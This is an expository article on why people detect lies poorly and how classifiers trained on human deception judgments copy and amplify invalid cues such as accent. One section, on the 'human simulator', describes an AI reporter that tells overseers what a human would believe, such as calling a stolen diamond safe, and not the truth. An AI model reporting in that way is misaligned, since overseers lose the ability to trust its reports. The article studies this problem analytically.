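| Plausibility of the account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
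| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Averting the gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Judges distrusted accounts that were short on detail, with some reason, since lies contained fewer details. They distrusted people who seemed incompetent even more, although liars seemed barely less competent than truthful speakers. A judge who relies on apparent competence will therefore mostly penalize people for making a poor impression.

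The validity figure for competence is uncertain, though, because it comes from three studies with 90 speakers in total, compared with 24 studies and 883 speakers for detail. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.20. Competence is also an impression, so part of its −0.59 correlation with judgments of deception may arise because observers think less of people they already suspect. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) uses "cue" only for specific behaviors and "demeanor" for broad impressions like this one. Hartwig and Bond found that such impressions were the strongest predictors of judgments, but they knew of no study that had identified which behaviors produce them.

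Judges also responded to things speakers can do little about. In 14 samples, people with babyish faces were less likely to be judged deceptive (a correlation of −0.37). The 2003 meta-analysis had no figure for whether baby-faced people really lie less.

People describe their own judgments least accurately when it comes to gaze. In a survey covering 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them concerned gaze, and people typically say that liars look away. Yet eye contact accounted for only about 2% of the variation in judgments. Averted gaze accounted for about 8%, but that figure comes from 202 speakers, compared with 1,178 for eye contact. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people do not know which behaviors they use. People describe a stereotype of the guilty, fidgeting liar when asked, but base their judgments mostly on something else.

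Observers judged speakers more deceptive when the speakers deliberately acted out the stereotypical nonverbal signs of lying, with a correlation of 0.38. Beliefs about verbal cues may also affect judgments a little. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people to list their beliefs about signs of deception and then to rate true and false autobiographical statements. People with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues gave slightly higher credibility ratings to the true statements, but they were no better at rating the false ones.

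### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists have offered two explanations for why people detect lies so badly. One is that judges rely on the wrong cues, so teaching them the right ones should help. The other is that liars and truthful people behave almost alike, so even the right cues are weak evidence and teaching them would help little.

Hartwig and Bond favored weak cues over wrong cues as the explanation for judges' errors, although the stereotype about gaze had made wrong cues seem the obvious answer. Across the 57 cues, validity and utilization correlated at 0.59, so judges tended to rely more on the cues that were more closely related to lying. Utilization differed significantly from validity for 22 cues, and in every case judges relied on the cue more than its validity justified. They had the direction right for 14 of the 22. The other eight had no significant relation to lying, so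 they may be invalid cues.

Most of this overreaction was uniform across cues. When the researchers divided the utilization figures by 2.77, the ratio of the two averages, only one of the 22 discrepancies remained significant. Uniform exaggeration does not reduce accuracy in the lens model, because G depends only on the relative weights of the cues.

The validity and utilization figures came largely from different studies, so Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison in 25 samples where researchers had measured both. The correlation rose to 0.72. It ranged from −0.68 to 0.97 across samples, and judges were more accurate in the studies where it was higher.

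For the full equation they needed studies that had predicted lying, or judgments of lying, from several cues at once. They found 59 samples for the former, with an average R_dec of 0.36, and 30 for the latter, with an average R_per of 0.63. They took accuracy, 0.21, from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis and solved for G:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Hartwig and Bond compared these numbers with a summary of 249 lens model studies on other kinds of judgment. In those studies, the cues' predictions correlated at 0.80 with the facts and 0.81 with the judgments, the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.80 with each other, and accuracy averaged 0.56. Judges of deception therefore weighted the cues unusually well, but the cues they had were unusually poor predictors of deception.

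| Hypothetical change | Accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges weight the cues perfectly (G = 1) | 0.23 |
| Judgments become as predictable as in other fields (R_per = 0.81) | 0.27 |
| Lying becomes as predictable as the facts in other fields (R_dec = 0.80) | 0.47 |

This would explain why training people to look for valid cues has produced little or no improvement. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, training in bogus cues and training in real ones both helped slightly. They recommend instead making liars behave more differently from truth-tellers. In a mock-theft experiment, both the thieves and the innocent participants had touched a briefcase. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on it, everyone had a plausible explanation, and observers could not tell who was lying. When the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked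 whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, thieves often denied having been near it, which gave observers a valid cue.

### How secure the match is

The weak-cue conclusion depends heavily on the estimated G of 0.93. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate G in any single study, so they divided one average by two others, each from a different collection of experiments. They also had to assume that the two sets of errors were unrelated. In other fields, the average correlation between these errors is between 0.02 and 0.06, and using those values in the full equation lowers G to between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges would then weight cues to lying about as well as people weight cues to other things.

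In a later study, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) pooled 144 samples in which researchers had used formulas to predict lying from two or more cues. The predictions correlated at 0.52 with lying, but this overstates how well the cues predict lying, because each formula was tested on the same statements it was fitted to. For new statements, they estimated a correlation of 0.42, or about 68% correct. Lies told by highly motivated speakers, most of whom were covering up a crime, were no easier to predict than other lies, which counts against the idea that high stakes make lies easier to detect.

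If 0.42 is closer to the truth than 0.36, the cues are stronger than the 2011 equation implied and judges use them less well. G would be 0.79 if the errors were uncorrelated and 0.63 if their correlation were 0.06. The comparison between remedies also changes in the second, least favorable case. Perfect weighting would raise accuracy from 0.21 to 0.31, and making lying as predictable as the facts in other fields would raise it to 0.35, so wrong weights would matter nearly as much as weak cues.

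The statistical formulas had an advantage over people because researchers had to fit them to many lies and truths told in similar circumstances, knowing which were which. The judges in the experiments had no such preparation, so the gap between their 54% accuracy and the formulas' 68% does not measure how careless they were.

Some experiments fit the wrong-cue explanation better than the averages do. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh had people play a game in which speakers could lie at will, and coded more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues, such as pauses and shifts of gaze. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs of lying within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers produced those signs more often when they were telling the truth. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that people also struggle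 to combine many cues into one verdict and do better when they rely only on the best one. If judges can improve without any change in the speakers' behavior, weak cues cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why 0.21 and 54% describe the same judgments

The equation's accuracy figure, a correlation of 0.21, and the 54% accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found come from the same meta-analysis. Neither is an error, but they differ because they use different units of analysis. When half the messages are lies and judges call half the messages lies, a correlation of r between verdicts and truth means that a share of 0.5 + r/2 of the verdicts are correct. A correlation of 0.21 would then imply about 60% accuracy, while 54% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08.

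The 54% is calculated from individual verdicts. Bond and DePaulo derived the 0.21 from a standardized difference, which is the difference in perceived honesty between truths and lies divided by a standard deviation (a measure of spread), generally taken across judges. In studies with lie-or-truth verdicts, each judge's score is a percentage over several messages, and these percentages vary less than single verdicts.

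Suppose each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, and judges on average believe 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies. If each verdict is scored as 0 or 100, the standard deviation is about 49 percentage points. The 8-point gap is then 0.16 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.08. If the scores are instead the percentages of truths and lies each judge believes, and judges differ only by luck, the standard deviation over eight messages is about 17 points. The same gap is then 0.46 standard deviations, or a correlation of 0.22. With 32 truths and 32 lies per judge, the correlation would reach 0.42, although the judges would be no better at detecting lies.

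For a developer whose training set contains one verdict per clip, 0.08 is the relevant number.

The difference in units also affects G. Hartwig and Bond's other two factors describe variation across speakers, and the judgment of each speaker is often pooled from many people (the median study had 88 judges). The 0.21 is on another scale, so dividing it by the other two makes the result hard to interpret, and the range of 0.73 to 0.86 is not adjusted for this. Hartwig and Bond urged researchers to fit the lens model within their own studies and report the match directly, which would avoid the problem.

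### Whether the valid cues are real

All of these calculations assume that the published cue validities are accurate. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that many of them are greatly inflated. He examined the data from cue research and simulated how such a literature develops when studies are small, few studies test each cue, and journals prefer positive results. A study with 40 speakers must find a correlation of at least 0.31 to reach statistical significance. If a cue's true correlation with lying is 0.10 and only significant results are published, every published estimate in the expected direction will be at least three times the true value.

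Inflation of this kind would make the cues even weaker than Hartwig and Bond thought, which seems to support their explanation. But it would also create a problem for their equation. If R_dec were below 0.33, G would have to exceed 1 to produce an accuracy of 0.21, which is impossible for a correlation. Either judges would have to be responding to something that researchers had not measured, or the mismatch in units would have to be distorting the calculation. There is some evidence against severe inflation, at least for combinations of cues. In their 2014 analysis, Hartwig and Bond found that these combinations predicted lying about as well in unpublished studies as in published ones.

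Specialists have not settled which cues are valid. For *What have we learned about cues to deception?*, Luke, Giolla and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 of the 122 researchers they had identified as having published on the subject. They asked whether liars show each of eight behaviors more than, less than or about as much as truthful people, and counted 80% agreement as a consensus. The experts reached consensus only on gaze aversion, the sign the public names most often. More than 80% said that liars and truthful people do not differ in how much they avert their gaze.

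Just over 70% of respondents said that liars give less detail, and nearly 70% said that liars are no more nervous than anyone else. Agreement on the remaining five behaviors was around 50% or lower. For four of those five, it would have stayed below 80% even if everyone who didn't reply had chosen the most popular answer.

Most experts accept detail as a sign of lying and reject nervousness, for reasons that are not obvious. In the 2003 meta-analysis, lies and truths differed by 0.30 standard deviations in detail and by 0.27 in nervousness, with similar precision. Luke and colleagues knew of no body of research showing that the effect of nervousness is close to zero. They conclude that nobody who recommends a particular cue to police or security staff can claim to speak for the field.

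## What a model fitted to judges' labels learns

A model trained on thousands of clips that officers have labeled can learn the officers' prejudices as easily as their sound judgment, because both follow patterns. The errors officers make on a bad day follow no pattern, so training can filter them out. A developer who does not know which cues are valid can therefore reasonably hope that training will remove these random errors, but not that it will separate valid cues from prejudices.

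### What training aims at

Most classifiers output a probability, and training adjusts them until those probabilities fit the labels. Suppose officers mark "deceptive" on a share q of all clips that look a certain way, and the model outputs the probability p for clips of that kind. A common penalty is the squared difference between the output and the label, counting "deceptive" as 1 and "truthful" as 0. The average penalty is then

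q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. The logarithmic penalty, which is more common for neural networks, is also lowest at that point. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches the probability that an officer would call the clip deceptive, and the calculation does not include whether the traveler was lying.

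How q relates to lying depends on the officers. Let z be the probability that the traveler in such a clip is lying, a the officers' chance of marking a lie "deceptive", and b their chance of marking a truth "deceptive". Then

q = b + (a − b)z

If a and b are the same for every kind of clip, and a is larger than b, then q rises whenever z rises. The model will therefore rank clips exactly as an ideal lie detector with the same information would, even if the officers are barely better than chance. At the rates in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, a is 0.47 and b is 0.39, so a clip that is certain to be truthful would score 0.39 and one that is certain to be a lie would score 0.47. The developer could not read these scores as probabilities of lying, and would need a large number of labels to measure such small differences. But the developer could still use the scores to find the clips most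 likely to be lies.

Error rates are constant only if nothing about a truthful person's appearance or manner makes a false accusation more likely. Research on cues contradicts this condition. For example, people who seem incompetent are distrusted. When an invalid cue influences judgments, q can rise while z stays the same, so q and z may rank cases differently.

Suppose half of all travelers give few details and half give many, and half of each group have a foreign accent. Of those who give few details, 60% are lying, compared with 40% of those who give many, regardless of accent. Officers are 10 percentage points more likely to mark a traveler "deceptive" if the traveler gives few details, and either 5 or 15 points more likely if the traveler has a foreign accent.

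| Traveler | Actually lying | Marked "deceptive" (5-point accent penalty) | Marked "deceptive" (15-point accent penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few details, foreign accent | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Few details, local accent | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Many details, foreign accent | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Many details, local accent | 40% | 35% | 35% |

The officers are right 51% of the time under either penalty, because the extra accusations fall equally on liars and truthful people. Suppose a model learns these percentages perfectly and flags the half of travelers with the highest scores. With the smaller penalty, it flags everyone who gave few details and is right 60% of the time. With the larger penalty, it flags everyone with a foreign accent and is right 50% of the time. A developer who knew only the officers' accuracy could not tell which model to expect.

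### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) drew the same distinction for AI systems much more capable than a lie detector. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening in the vault. The developers train it on answers from people who have watched the video.

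Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" would report what the AI has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" would work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that instead. If a thief swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator would report that the diamond was gone, while the human simulator would report it safe.

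Christiano and colleagues focus on the case in which people label every training example correctly. Both reporters then fit the training data equally well, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. The researchers mostly set this possibility aside, partly because they see plausible ways to keep errors out of the training set.

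People judging whether someone is lying are wrong nearly as often as they are right. In Bond and DePaulo's experiments, a perfect lie detector would have matched 54% of the judges' verdicts, while a program that always answered "truthful" would have matched about 56%. A developer who chose the system that matched the most labels would therefore pick that program over the perfect lie detector.

The analogy is imperfect because the AI in the vault must determine what happened to the diamond to predict the camera's picture, whereas a classifier trained on officers' marks never had to determine who was lying. The classifier may therefore contain no information about who was lying for a direct translator to report.

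### How a model can beat the people it copies

A model that imitates its judges can be more accurate than they are. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, argued that experts often have a reasonable policy but apply it unevenly. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead a clinician to rate the same case differently on different days, and this randomness can only reduce accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the clinician's ratings applies the same policy consistently. Psychologists use the term "judgmental bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The method requires no record of the right answers, so it is attractive when the truth is unknown.

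Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist's ratings with the weighted sum of 11 scores that best predicted them, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were modeled on. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

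The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better than a model of one psychologist and had a correlation of 0.35. A model fitted to that average reached 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model could remove little more, and it lost some useful judgment that a weighted sum could not capture.

The lens equation explains the gain. A model of the judge is a weighted sum of cues. Regression divides lying into a part that the cues predict and a remainder that has no correlation with any of them, and therefore none with the model. The model can track lying only through the predictable part. It correlates with that part at G, the matching index, and that part correlates with lying at R_dec, so

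r_model = R_dec × G

The judge's accuracy has an additional factor, R_per, which is below 1 because people are inconsistent. If the judge's remaining errors are unrelated to lying, the model's accuracy is the judge's accuracy divided by R_per.

For lie detection, Hartwig and Bond's estimates give the model a correlation of 0.36 × 0.93, or about 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the judges. By the conversion that equates a correlation of 0.42 with 68% correct, 0.33 is about 64%. The model's advantage shrinks if judges also respond to valid cues that the researchers did not measure, because the model leaves those cues out. With the lower values of G, from 0.73 to 0.86, the model's correlation would be between 0.26 and 0.31, which is still higher than the judges'.

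The mismatch of scales that affects G also affects these estimates, so 0.33 illustrates how the gain arises but is not a reliable forecast of its size.

Later reviews found a similar advantage in many fields. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to predicting stock prices. On average, the model's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the judge's. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, though Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analyzed 259 sets of judging conditions and found that models gained most when the judges were inconsistent and the outcome was predictable from the cues. Lie detection meets only the first condition, because lies are hard to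 predict. The gain was also larger when researchers gave judges the cue values than when judges had to infer them, as people must when they watch a stranger.

In the only lie-detection task in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, most of the models were less accurate than the people they modeled. For *Statistical Versus Clinical Lie Detection* (1981), Szucko and Kleinmuntz had 15 students steal from a desk on campus and 15 others take a walk, then sent all 30 for a polygraph test. Six experienced interpreters rated the charts. Multiplying R_dec by G for each interpreter gives the accuracy of a model of that interpreter. Five of the six models were less accurate than their interpreters, and the average accuracy was about 0.17 for the models and 0.23 for the interpreters. Most of the interpreters seem to have picked up something valid in the charts that a weighted sum of the measurements did not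 capture.

A modern neural network might capture some of what a weighted sum misses, because it can learn that a cue matters only in combination with others. That flexibility would also let it learn more complicated prejudices, such as distrusting pauses only when the speaker has a foreign accent.

### What the advantage depends on

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, suggested that these models may succeed because any weighted sum tends to beat human judges as long as its weights have the right signs. If so, the judge contributes little beyond knowing whether each cue counts for or against a conclusion. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes later treated models of judges as one kind of "improper" model, meaning one whose weights are not chosen to best fit the outcome.

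The direction of a model's cue weights can matter more than their proportions, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose four cues each correlate at 0.20 with lying, a fifth is unrelated to it, and the five are unrelated to one another. The table shows how well a model would track lying with different weights learned from the judges.

| Weights learned from the judges | Model's correlation with lying |
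|---|---|
| Four valid cues, weighted equally | 0.40 |
| Four valid cues, weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.37 |
| Four valid cues, weighted equally, but one in the wrong direction | 0.20 |
| Four valid cues, weighted equally, plus the invalid cue at four times the weight of each | 0.18 |

A model loses little accuracy when it weights the cues in badly wrong proportions, but it loses at least half its accuracy when it reverses one cue or relies heavily on an invalid one. So a model of the judges is useful only if valid cues exist and the judges use them in the right direction. The model's input must also include those cues without too many invalid ones, and the cases it is later used on must resemble those in its training set.

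There is reasonably good evidence that combinations of behaviors are valid cues to lying. They correlate with it at about 0.4, although publication bias may have inflated the apparent strength of some individual cues. Researchers dispute whether polygraph charts contain valid cues. Szucko and Kleinmuntz concluded that the charts contained enough information to separate thieves from non-thieves and that interpreters used it poorly. Ben-Shakhar and Lieblich, in *On statistical detection of deception*, replied that even a sophisticated statistical analysis of such charts would not predict deception effectively. Szucko and Kleinmuntz had charts from only 30 people, and weights fitted to so few people tend to look more accurate than they are.

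Judges use cues in roughly the right direction on average, but in some of Hartwig and Bond's samples they had the cues largely backwards. A model fitted to verdicts like those will also have the cues backwards, and will mistake liars for truthful people more consistently than the judges did. Modeling a group of judges does not solve this problem, because it removes the quirks of individuals but keeps any misconception they share, as Cronbach and Gleser pointed out in a 1965 textbook that Goldberg quotes.

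Goldberg's models received only scores from a psychiatric questionnaire, so they could not learn a prejudice about faces. A network trained on video receives the face, the clothes, the lighting and perhaps the accent, along with any signs of lying. It may also miss more useful cues, such as a story's plausibility and amount of detail, which depend on words. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, people who watched silent video detected lies at almost exactly chance level, so a model of their verdicts would have almost no accuracy to build on.

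Accuracy can also vary between sites. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and the same 29 psychologists rated all of them from the same questionnaire. The typical model's correlation with the diagnoses ranged from 0.13 to 0.48 across the sites, and at two of them the typical psychologist did better than the model. If a canceled flight has put everyone at a checkpoint on edge, an officer might realize this and make allowances, but a model with fixed weights would still give irritation the weight it had in training.

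If labels have no validity, a more consistent version of them usually has none either. When a judge's accuracy is zero and the judge's leftover errors are unrelated to lying, R_dec × G must be zero. This can happen because the cues contain no information about lying, as with the astrologers who consulted birth dates, or because the judges' weights have no overall relation to the valid cues that are present. For example, if liars give fewer details but officers respond only to accents, R_dec is above zero and G is zero. The clips would contain the information the developer wants, but training on the officers' marks would not teach a model to use it.

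A rare exception is a judge who has a sound policy but still performs near chance. One of Szucko and Kleinmuntz's interpreters had a correlation of 0.08 with the truth but a G of 0.76, and a model of this interpreter would have correlated with the truth at about 0.40. This may be luck, since the charts came from only 30 students. A developer who didn't know the truth also could not have told this interpreter apart from the other five.

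### The same recordings with both kinds of label

Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020), in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, trained classifiers on both judgments and known truth for the same recordings. In the recorded interviews, native speakers of American English and of Mandarin answered 24 questions about their lives, all in English. The researchers told each speaker to lie on a random half of the questions and paid speakers who fooled the interviewer.

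The judgments came from LieCatcher, an online game built to collect them. Players heard one answer at a time and marked it as truth or lie. 431 people judged 5,340 answers, with three people judging each one. They were right 49.93% of the time, and only 50.75% of the time when all three agreed. Agreement was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

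The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether people would trust an answer, using features of the speaker's voice, words and background. They tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. It reached a macro-F1 of 66.1, compared with 45 for random guessing. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally. The best model of the same type trained to predict lies from the same features scored 55.5. Guessing would have scored about 50, since about half of the answers were lies.

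A model could therefore learn something about what people trust from labels that were no better than coin flips at identifying lies. Raters' trust depended partly on the speaker's background. They believed 73.5% of answers from native speakers of English and 66.6% of answers from native speakers of Mandarin. The researchers balanced the game by native language, and both groups lied on half of their questions, so this difference gave no information about who was lying. Adding speaker traits, including native language, gender and personality scores, made the model slightly better at predicting the raters' opinions, raising the trust classifier's macro-F1 from 64.9 to 66.1. The traits were useless for predicting trust on their own.

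Trust may not be inherently easier to predict than lying, despite the scores of 66.1 for trust and 55.5 for lies. For trust, the researchers used only the 2,189 answers on which all three raters agreed, presumably the clearest cases, and left out the other 59%. They did not tune the lie classifier or select features for it. An earlier system from the same group, with tuning and more data, reached an F1 score of 69.8 at detecting lies in these interviews.

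Chen and colleagues did not report how often the trust classifier's judgments matched the truth, but their other figures make high accuracy unlikely. A classifier that matched the raters on every answer where they were unanimous would have been right on 50.75% of those answers. An imperfect copy could do better only if it happened to be right more often than the raters when it disagreed with them.

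The raters did no better than chance, even though many of the cues they responded to were valid. The researchers identified 31 features that distinguished answers people mistrusted from those they trusted, and 20 of these (65%) also distinguished lies from truths in the same direction. Raters were suspicious of "um" and "uh", hedging phrases and long answers, and all three were more common in lies.

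This could be partly because a cue can be statistically significant and still be nearly useless. With 5,340 answers, a correlation of about 0.05 passes the strictest significance test in the paper, but a cue that weak would raise accuracy from 50% to only about 52%. Overlap among the 20 valid cues could also contribute. Nine of them measure how long or elaborate an answer was, so the 20 cues amount to far fewer than 20 separate pieces of evidence.

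The count of valid cues also doesn't show how much each cue influenced raters. Only 3 of the 11 vocal cues that raters responded to were valid, yet vocal features predicted trust better than any other group of features. Raters trusted people who spoke quickly, although speed had no relation to honesty. They trusted voices that reached a higher pitch, although such voices were more common in lies. Response latency, the delay before a speaker began to answer, also strongly influenced trust but did not help identify lies. That comparison is imperfect because raters did not hear the silence between the question and the start of the recording. Errors like these could have canceled the small benefit of the valid cues.

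Asking raters about their methods would not have helped a developer identify the more accurate raters. None of the strategies they described was associated with higher accuracy, and raters who said they listened for the speaker's confidence scored about three points below average.

The earlier system's score of 69.8 shows that these interviews contained usable evidence of lying. The raters' verdicts reflected almost none of it, so a developer who had only those verdicts could not have trained a comparable lie detector.

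## How training and use amplify invalid cues

LieCatcher's players believed native English speakers about seven percentage points more often than native Mandarin speakers, though both groups lied equally often. A model trained on the players' verdicts might reproduce that gap or widen it, perhaps until it believed nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other. Widening the gap would be amplification, which means that the model's outputs, or later human judgments, depend more strongly on a cue than the original labels did.

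Researchers measure amplification by subtracting the gap in the labels from the gap in the outputs. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, uses this simple difference. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use a more general version that Wang and Russakovsky introduced in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021). A score of zero means the model copied the gap, a positive score means it amplified the gap, and a negative score means it reduced the gap. A model that scores zero can still be badly biased if its labels are.

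When the imaginary officers were 15 percentage points more likely to suspect travelers with foreign accents, the model that flagged the highest-scoring half of travelers widened that gap to 100 points. When the accent gap was 5 points, the model eliminated it and widened the gap for detail, a valid cue, from 10 points to 100. Amplification can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the cue is valid.

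### How a slight tendency becomes a rule

Suppose judges say "lie" for 55% of hesitant speakers and 45% of fluent ones, and a classifier trained on their judgments has no cue except hesitation. It will learn to assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, matching the judges. But most uses require a yes or a no, and the usual rule is to answer "lie" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. The classifier will then label only the hesitant speakers as liars, and all of them.

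This behavior scores higher on ordinary accuracy measures. The all-or-nothing classifier matches 55% of the judges' labels. A classifier that kept the judges' proportions, by marking a random 55% of hesitant speakers and 45% of fluent ones, would match only 50.5%. A developer who compared the two scores would choose the classifier that amplifies the cue. The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.6, the classifier would flag nobody, and the gap between hesitant and fluent speakers would disappear.

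Combining several people's judgments can amplify a tendency before training begins. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of calling a hesitant speaker a liar, the chance that a majority will do so is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of calling a hesitant speaker a liar, the majority of 11 raters will do so 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Majority voting improves accuracy when individual raters are usually right, but it also amplifies any bias they share. The amplification depends on independent judgments. If six in ten hesitant speakers look shifty to every rater and the other four look shifty to none, the majority will still call 60% of them liars. A developer can avoid the effect by training on the share of votes instead of the majority answer.

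Some developers go further and discard every case on which raters disagree. Three independent raters would unanimously call 21.6% of the hesitant speakers liars and 6.4% truthful, so 77% of the hesitant speakers who remain are labeled "lie". The table also includes fluent speakers, whom each rater has a 40% chance of calling liars.

| How the developer uses the judgments | Hesitant speakers labeled "lie" | Fluent speakers labeled "lie" | Gap in points |
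|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per case | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Unanimous cases only | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Classifier with a threshold of 0.5, trained on any of these | 100% | 0% | 100 |

In LieCatcher, unanimous verdicts were less than one percentage point more accurate than single ones, so agreement was hardly the sign of accuracy that developers hope for when they filter labels by it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless trained their trust classifier only on unanimous answers, so the players' shared cues may have influenced the training set more than they influenced individual votes.

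A model can also learn to rely on an attribute that the judges ignored. Suppose officers respond only to hesitation, marking 55% of travelers who hesitate and 45% of those who don't. Suppose also that 80% of second-language speakers hesitate, compared with 40% of native speakers. The officers will then mark 53% of second-language speakers and 49% of native speakers. If a classifier can detect an accent but not hesitation, and its threshold is 0.5, it will flag every second-language speaker, including the 20% who did not hesitate. Similarly, if officers distrusted high voices, a model could use sex as a proxy for pitch.

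Deleting the attribute from the data may not help, because other features can reveal it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyzes labels that favor one sex by a fixed amount. A model that perfectly learns such labels picks up the bias in proportion to how well its inputs reveal an applicant's sex. The model's scores contain at most as much of this bias as the labels did, so any amplification must come from a later step, such as thresholding. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels did the most damage in datasets where other features strongly indicated group membership. In some of those cases, the disadvantaged group would have been better off with no examples in the training set.

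### When classifiers amplify and when they do not

Hall and colleagues used standard collections of small images to test when neural networks amplify a correlation. They randomly divided the object categories into two classes and inverted some of the images, a change that a network can easily spot but that has nothing to do with the object shown. By inverting more images in one class than in the other, they created a correlation of known strength between inversion and class. The networks consistently amplified correlations of intermediate strength. There was no correlation to amplify when inversion was unrelated to class, and the correlation could not get any stronger when inversion already predicted class perfectly.

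The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the object became the irrelevant attribute. Early in training, the network now dampened the correlation. In another experiment, they blended two photographs, one that determined the class and one that determined the group. Networks dampened the correlation when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when the group photograph was much more visible than the other. Hall and colleagues conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class.

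Lie detection seems to meet that condition, because a network can recognize sex or accent far more easily than it can recognize whatever made an officer suspicious of a particular answer. But this is an inference from experiments that used correctly labeled pictures, not judgments of people.

Amplification also depends on choices that a developer controls. In the image experiments, it was strongest early in training, and networks that were too small or too large amplified more than mid-sized ones. Beyond a certain dataset size, more data reduced amplification. Very small datasets also reduced it, apparently because the networks failed to learn the correlation. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives effects of this kind mathematically from a model's size, the balance between groups and the noise in the labels.

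Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, found that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can also amplify bias by giving too much weight to moderately predictive features when data are scarce. Removing selected features reduced the bias without lowering accuracy. Deception datasets are prone to this problem because their cues are weak and some of the datasets contain only about a hundred clips.

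Even a simple model can amplify a disparity in real data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to COMPAS, a widely used dataset on American criminal defendants. The researchers compared outcomes for Black and white defendants with a ratio that equals 1 when both groups fare equally well. The ratio fell from 0.48 in the training data to about 0.38 in the model's predictions.

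### A network that exaggerated its judges' lean

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to a neural network and back to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people viewed 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs, so they knew that exactly half the arrays were sadder. Participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

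A neural network trained on those 5,000 answers classified 65.33% of new arrays as more sad. The researchers had already checked that it could do the task by training it on the correct answers. To find out why it exaggerated the participants' lean toward "more sad", they retrained it on two more sets of labels, one almost entirely correct and one random. The table gives each set's lean, measured as the percentage points of "more sad" answers above 50%.

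| Training labels | Labels correct | Lean in labels | Network correct | Lean in network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The network copied the three-point lean when the labels were nearly all correct, but answered "more sad" every time when they were random. Thresholding explains the difference. If 53% of labels say "more sad" and nothing in the images predicts the label, then "more sad" is the best guess for every array. A strong signal in the images would outweigh the lean in most cases, but noisy labels weaken that signal.

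The network trained on people's answers was also slightly more accurate than the people, at 66% compared with 63%. So a model can be more accurate than the people whose judgments it learned from, as Goldberg's was, while exaggerating one of their errors fivefold.

Judgments of lying are noisier than these judgments of faces, so they should be more vulnerable to amplification. Bond and DePaulo's judges called 56% of messages truthful. A classifier trained on their verdicts would call almost everyone truthful, unless it found cues that made a "deceptive" verdict more likely than not for some speakers.

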